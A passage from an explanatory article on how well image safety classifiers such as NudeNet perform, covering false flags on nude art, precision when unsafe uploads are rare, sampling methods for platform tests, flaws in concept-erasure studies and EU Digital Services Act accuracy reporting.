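|---|---|---|---|---|
| Censored artworks | 143 | 34.7% | 47.9% | 21.5% |
| WikiArt nudes | 3,173 | 8.0% | 35.8% | 7.4% |
| Pornography from Reddit | 3,043 | 95.8% | 94.7% | 72.2% |

NudeNet's developers report an accuracy of 94.7% on 2,000 of their own images. That score is a fair guide to how well NudeNet recognises new pornography, since it caught 95.8% of the Reddit pictures. But the score doesn't show how often NudeNet flags art, and it flagged a third of the censored artworks. Private Detector flagged the least art, but it also missed more than a quarter of the pornography, so it flags less nudity overall and isn't necessarily better at recognising art.

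The censored works are probably harder to classify than most nude art, because platforms had already removed them all, perhaps with similar software. The WikiArt figures may be closer to what a museum would see on its own account. Riccio and colleagues also counted all artistic nudity as safe, so some of the flags they treated as errors would be correct on a platform that bans realistic nudity whatever its purpose.

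The three classifiers agreed on 60 of the 143 works, flagging 5 and passing 55. They disagreed on the other 83 (58%), so whether a platform flagged one of those works would depend on which classifier it used.

Riccio and colleagues then fine-tuned the classifiers on WikiArt nudes as safe examples and Reddit pornography as unsafe ones. All three now classified more than 95% of held-out images from these two sources correctly. The share of censored works correctly passed as safe fell from 65.3% to 64.3% for NudeNet and from 78.5% to 57.9% for Private Detector, and rose from 52.1% to 57.9% for OpenNSFW2.

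A platform that looked only at scores on images from the training sources would have concluded that fine-tuning had solved the problem. One possible explanation for the misleading scores is that each source supplied only one label. A classifier could do well on both sources by learning to label paintings safe and photographs unsafe, but it could then mislabel many of the censored works, two-thirds of which are photographs or photorealistic drawings. The researchers didn't test this explanation, and suggest instead that an image alone may not contain enough information to tell art from pornography.

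They had more success with CLIP, which they did not train on these images. They compared each picture with ten phrases, such as "Fine Art Nudity" and "Adult Material". This method correctly passed 84.7% of the censored works and 97.9% of the WikiArt nudes but caught only 82.8% of the pornography, 13 percentage points less than NudeNet.

### A detector that misses nudity on its home images

In *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) audited the version of NudeNet that locates exposed body parts. They picked 300 easily recognisable nude pictures from each of three sources: NudeNet's training and test data, LAION, and Stable Diffusion. They checked six kinds of body part in each picture, for a total of 1,800 checks per source.

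| Source | Checks where NudeNet missed a body part | Pictures where it found nothing |
|---|---|---|
| NudeNet's own data | 21.1% | 32% |
| LAION | 24.8% | 42% |
| Stable Diffusion | 11.9% | 27% |

The middle column understates the problem because most pictures don't show all six body parts, and the 1,800 checks include parts that aren't visible. A platform would care more about the last column, because a picture gets through if NudeNet finds nothing in it.

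These poor results aren't evidence of leakage. Leakage should make a classifier look better on images from its own sources, but NudeNet did worse on its own data than on Stable Diffusion's pictures. In a larger test that also included pictures without nudity, its recall was 50% on its own data, 51% on LAION and 57% on generated images. A platform that relied on NudeNet would still miss many nude pictures, perhaps because the threshold is high or because body parts are small or partly hidden.

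The audit also seems to contradict Riccio and colleagues, who found that NudeNet caught nearly all the pornography. They used a different version, which classifies the whole picture, and tested it on different images. A platform therefore has to test the exact version and threshold it plans to use.

The art results don't demonstrate leakage either. A classifier can fail on nude art because its training data contained little of it, even if the training set contained no test images. To show leakage, an evaluator needs the evidence described earlier, such as copies, altered logos or a model retrained without one source. These tests of unfamiliar images show only what can go wrong when a platform relies on a score from images that share the classifier's training sources.

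### When unsafe images are rare

On most platforms, only a small share of uploads is unsafe. If u is that share, then

precision = (recall × u) / (recall × u + false positive rate × (1 − u)).

The table applies this to 100,000 images. The first two rows use the classifier's error rates on images from its own training sources, and the last two use higher values of both rates, for unfamiliar images. An unsafe share of 40% matches UnsafeBench, and 1% is plausible for a platform with mostly harmless uploads.

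| Recall | False positive rate | Share unsafe | Unsafe, flagged | Safe, flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 40% | 36,000 | 3,000 | 92% |
| 90% | 5% | 1% | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| 70% | 10% | 40% | 28,000 | 6,000 | 82% |
| 70% | 10% | 1% | 700 | 9,900 | 7% |

Most of the fall in precision comes from the lower share of unsafe images, as it did for LAION's filter in the earlier example. But worse error rates also matter more when unsafe images are rare. When 40% of images are unsafe, they reduce precision from 92% to 82%, which might be acceptable. When only 1% are unsafe, moderators would have to review 14 safe images for every unsafe one, up from between five and six with the original error rates.

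If 1% of a platform's images are unsafe, a classifier with 90% recall would need a false positive rate of about 0.9% for half of its flags to be correct. Few published tests are large enough to measure such a low rate well. A false positive rate of 0.5% would give a precision of 65%, and a rate of 1.5% would give 38%, but a test with 200 safe images would typically produce one false alarm in the first case and three in the second.

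### Testing on recent uploads

A local test measures these rates directly.

1. Draw images at random from recent uploads, before any existing filter has removed some of them. Keep the date and uploader of each image, so that reposts and galleries can count as groups.
2. Ask two people to label every image under the platform's written policy without seeing the classifier's score. A third person settles disagreements.
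3. Keep the unclear images, because the classifier will have to process them too.
4. Run the exact version of the classifier that the platform would install, and save the raw scores.
5. Calculate recall, precision and the false positive rate, both overall and for important groups such as each category of harm, art and AI-generated pictures.

The difficulty is finding enough unsafe images. To estimate a recall of r within a margin of d, with 95% confidence, the platform needs about

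1.96² × r × (1 − r) / d²

unsafe images. For a recall of 80% and a margin of 5 percentage points, that is 246. If 1% of uploads are unsafe, people would have to label about 24,600 random images to find them. The false positive rate is much cheaper to estimate. About 1,800 safe images are enough to measure a rate of 5% within one point.

The platform can find more unsafe images by sampling according to the classifier's score. It runs the classifier on all of a month's uploads, divides them into bands by score, and labels a random sample from each band. The table shows an invented platform with a million uploads.

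| Score | Uploads | Labelled | Unsafe among the labelled | Estimated unsafe uploads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1 | 20,000 | 1,000 | 300 | 6,000 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 50,000 | 1,000 | 40 | 2,000 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 130,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 1,300 |
| 0 to 0.1 | 800,000 | 2,000 | 2 | 800 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 352 | 10,100 |

Of the 5,000 labeled images, 352 were unsafe, while a random sample of the same size would have contained about 50. But the platform can't calculate recall directly from the 352, because the sample contains a much larger share of the high-scoring uploads than of the low-scoring ones. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flagged 340 of the 352, and the resulting recall of 97% is far too high.

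To correct for this, the platform multiplies the share of unsafe images in each band by the number of uploads in that band. In the top band, 30% of the labelled images are unsafe, so an estimated 6,000 of the band's 20,000 uploads are unsafe. The classifier flags an estimated 8,000 of the 10,100 unsafe uploads, so its recall is 79%.

This estimate is still rough. The bottom band contains 800,000 uploads, and each unsafe image in its sample stands for 400 of them. If the labellers had found three unsafe images in that sample instead of two, the estimated recall would have been 76%. The margin of error for the whole sample is about 11 points.

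Most of the uncertainty comes from the low-scoring bands, so extra labels are most useful there. With 5,000 labels in the band from 0.1 to 0.5 and 10,000 in the lowest band, the margin of error falls to about 5 points. The total across all bands is then 17,000 labels, about 30% fewer than a purely random sample would need. Sampling by score helps a lot with measuring precision and finding examples of rare harms, but it saves less work in measuring recall, because the missed images are scattered among hundreds of thousands of harmless ones.

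A second classifier can help find harmful images that the first one missed. If it works differently from the first, the platform can divide the low-scoring uploads again by the second classifier's score and label more of those with high scores. User reports can serve the same purpose. In both cases, the platform still has to label some of the remaining images and weight the results, or it will count only the misses that the second classifier or the reports flagged.

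A small platform that can't label 17,000 images can still learn a lot by labeling 3,500. On the invented platform, labeling 500 flagged images would be enough to estimate the classifier's precision to within about 3 percentage points. The platform could then label 3,000 images that the classifier had passed. If none were unsafe, it could be about 95% confident that no more than 0.1% of all passed images are unsafe, since the upper limit when no unsafe images are found is roughly 3 divided by the number checked.

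### Setting the threshold and repeating the test

The same labels show what would happen at other thresholds.

| Threshold | Uploads flagged | Recall | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70,000 | 79% | 11% | 6.3% |
| 0.8 | 20,000 | 59% | 30% | 1.4% |

Neither threshold is good enough for automatic removal, because most of the removed pictures would be safe. Either could help choose which pictures moderators review. The right threshold depends on how many pictures the moderators can review and how much harm a missed unsafe picture does. A platform may want different thresholds for different categories, for example a low one for self-harm and a higher one for nudity.

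A platform also introduces leakage if it chooses the threshold that looks best on a set of labelled images and then reports the score on the same images. It should instead set the threshold on one month's uploads and measure the result on the next month's. This also shows whether the threshold still works after the uploads have changed a little.

A platform can use the labelled sample to compare several classifiers, as long as it keeps the same weights. This comparison is more relevant than published scores, which can rank classifiers differently. Fine-tuned VLMs such as QwenGuard did well on their home test set and poorly elsewhere. The comparison should include the platform's current system, since even a mediocre classifier may improve on it.

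A platform should repeat the test regularly, and whenever it changes its policy, installs a new version of the classifier or notices a new kind of upload. If it keeps an older set of labelled images, it can run a new version on both the old and the new set. A drop on the new images alone suggests the uploads have changed, while a drop on both suggests the classifier has got worse. Once developers have used any of these images for training, the platform needs a fresh sample for its next test.

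### Harm to users and artists

A false positive can mean someone loses a post, an audience or an account. Riccio and colleagues point out that artists depend on social media to show their work, so removals can have serious economic, professional and personal consequences.

These mistakes are more common for some subjects and artists than for others. On the WikiArt nudes, NudeNet flagged 8.3% of the works showing women and 5.5% of those showing men, while Private Detector flagged 7.7% and 4.5%. All three classifiers flagged 11 of the 53 nudes by the painter Zinaida Serebriakova but only 3 of the 54 by Amedeo Modigliani. An overall false positive rate would not show that one artist's work is much more likely to be wrongly flagged than another's.

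Appeals give some idea of how many removals are wrong. In late 2024, Meta acted against 66.6 million pieces of content for nudity and sexual activity, about twice as many as in the previous quarter. Davy notes in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* that appeals stayed at about the same number while successful appeals more than doubled. At least some of the additional removals were therefore probably mistakes, although Meta's figures don't show whether a classifier or a person made them.

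Appeals can't replace testing the classifier on the platform's own images. Many people never appeal, and some groups appeal more than others, so the share of removals that are overturned doesn't measure the share that were wrong. Appeals also provide no information about the unsafe images that the classifier missed.

### Errors in research on image generators

Researchers also use these classifiers to measure how well other systems work. In work on concept erasure, for example, they alter an image generator to stop it from producing nudity, give it prompts designed to provoke nudity, and count how many of the pictures NudeNet flags. The published result therefore includes the classifier's errors.

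Studies run NudeNet with different settings. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) counts a picture as nude if NudeNet gives any exposed body part a score above 0.45. *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.7 and considers only four kinds of body part. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses 0.8 because NudeNet raises too many false alarms at lower thresholds. Readers can't compare the rates in these papers directly, even though they all come from NudeNet.

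False alarms can make up most of what a classifier flags. *TEA* (2026) compares two classifiers on the same pictures from FLUX.1-dev, an image generator, before any erasure. On one set of prompts, NudeNet flagged 67.9% of the pictures, while LlavaGuard rated 11.5% as sexually explicit or nude. After erasure, many of the pictures that NudeNet still flagged showed clothed people with a bare midriff or shoulders. *VisualErase* (2026) lists other causes of NudeNet's false alarms, including blurred areas, male torsos, armour and puppets.

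Some of the gap between NudeNet and LlavaGuard comes from different definitions, since LlavaGuard applies a policy and NudeNet detects body parts. When the two disagree about a picture, it takes human labels to tell which is right.

In other studies, NudeNet may miss much of the nudity. If a classifier's error rates are known, researchers can estimate the true share of nude pictures:

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate).

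Liu and colleagues' figures for Stable Diffusion pictures imply a recall of 57% and a false positive rate of 0.2%. With these error rates, if NudeNet flagged 10% of a generator's pictures, the true share would be about 17%. But this correction would be badly wrong for the pictures in *TEA*, where false alarms seem to be common. Researchers have to measure the error rates on a sample of the pictures they are studying.

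Liu and colleagues also found that Q16 recognised only 5.8% of the nude pictures from Stable Diffusion. Q16's training data contained almost no sexual content, so the low rate is mainly a sign that researchers have used Q16 for something it can't do.

Comparisons between generators can be more reliable than the measured rates of unsafe output. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, trained the same image generator on datasets with different shares of unsafe images and checked the output with four safety classifiers. For the generator whose training data contained no images that LlavaGuard had labelled unsafe, the share of unsafe output ranged from 9.2% to 19.3%, depending on the classifier. But among the generators trained on about eight million images, all four classifiers gave the lowest rate to this generator and higher rates to those trained on more unsafe images.

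Using several classifiers was important because LlavaGuard had also filtered the training data. A generator trained on pictures that LlavaGuard rates as safe could have learned to produce pictures that pass LlavaGuard in particular. The other three classifiers agreed on the ranking, so this is unlikely to explain it.

A ranking is less reliable when the generators produce different kinds of pictures. If one erasure method tends to blur people and another gives them clothes, NudeNet may raise more false alarms for one than for the other. *VisualErase* addresses this by combining LlavaGuard's answers with NudeNet's scores. It uses the same thresholds for every generator, set from 83 pictures whose origin was hidden during labelling. The sample is small, but this is the kind of local test a platform would run.

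### What EU platforms have to report

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation tools (Article 15(1)(e), quoted in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*). Micro and small enterprises are exempt unless they run a very large platform, which the Act defines as one with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

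The duty has applied since 17 February 2024. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced common templates, which platforms have had to use since 1 July 2025. Very large platforms report every six months and others once a year, within two months of the end of each period. Smaller platforms' first full year under the templates is 2026, so their reports for that year are due by the end of February 2027.

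Article 15 doesn't define accuracy or state which images a company should use to measure it, so its wording doesn't rule out a score measured on images from the classifier's own training sources. Davy considers the figures published under this provision essentially meaningless and argues for precision and recall instead. The new templates include both measures, according to *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026), a study of the first reports from eight very large platforms, which cover the second half of 2025.

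The three figures together show something about how each company measured them. If accuracy, precision and recall all describe the same set of posts, the share of those posts that broke the rules must be

(1 − accuracy) / (1 − recall + recall × (1 − precision) / precision).

The last column of the table gives the result for six of the platforms. The figures cover all kinds of content, not just images.

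| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share breaking the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% or less |
| YouTube (without ads) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1.1% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 74% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible |

YouTube reports an accuracy of almost 99% and a recall close to zero. If only 1.1% of the posts broke the rules, a system that never removed anything would have almost the same accuracy. Facebook's accuracy rounds to 100%, although its system missed nearly half of the posts it should have caught.

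TikTok probably measured its system mainly on posts that had already aroused suspicion, since it is hard to believe that 96% of everything on the platform breaks the rules. If so, its precision and recall are a poor guide to how the system handles ordinary uploads, and they can't be compared with YouTube's. Snapchat's figures can't all come from the same posts, because its precision and recall imply an accuracy of at least 88%, even allowing for rounding. Perhaps the company averaged results from different countries.

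Very large platforms must also break the figures down by official EU language. Pinterest didn't, which Trujillo and colleagues attribute to the visual nature of its content. For an image classifier, results by category of harm and by kind of image would be more useful than a breakdown by language. A company that has run a local test could publish those results along with the number of images labelled, how it chose them and what share was unsafe, so that readers could interpret the accuracy figure.
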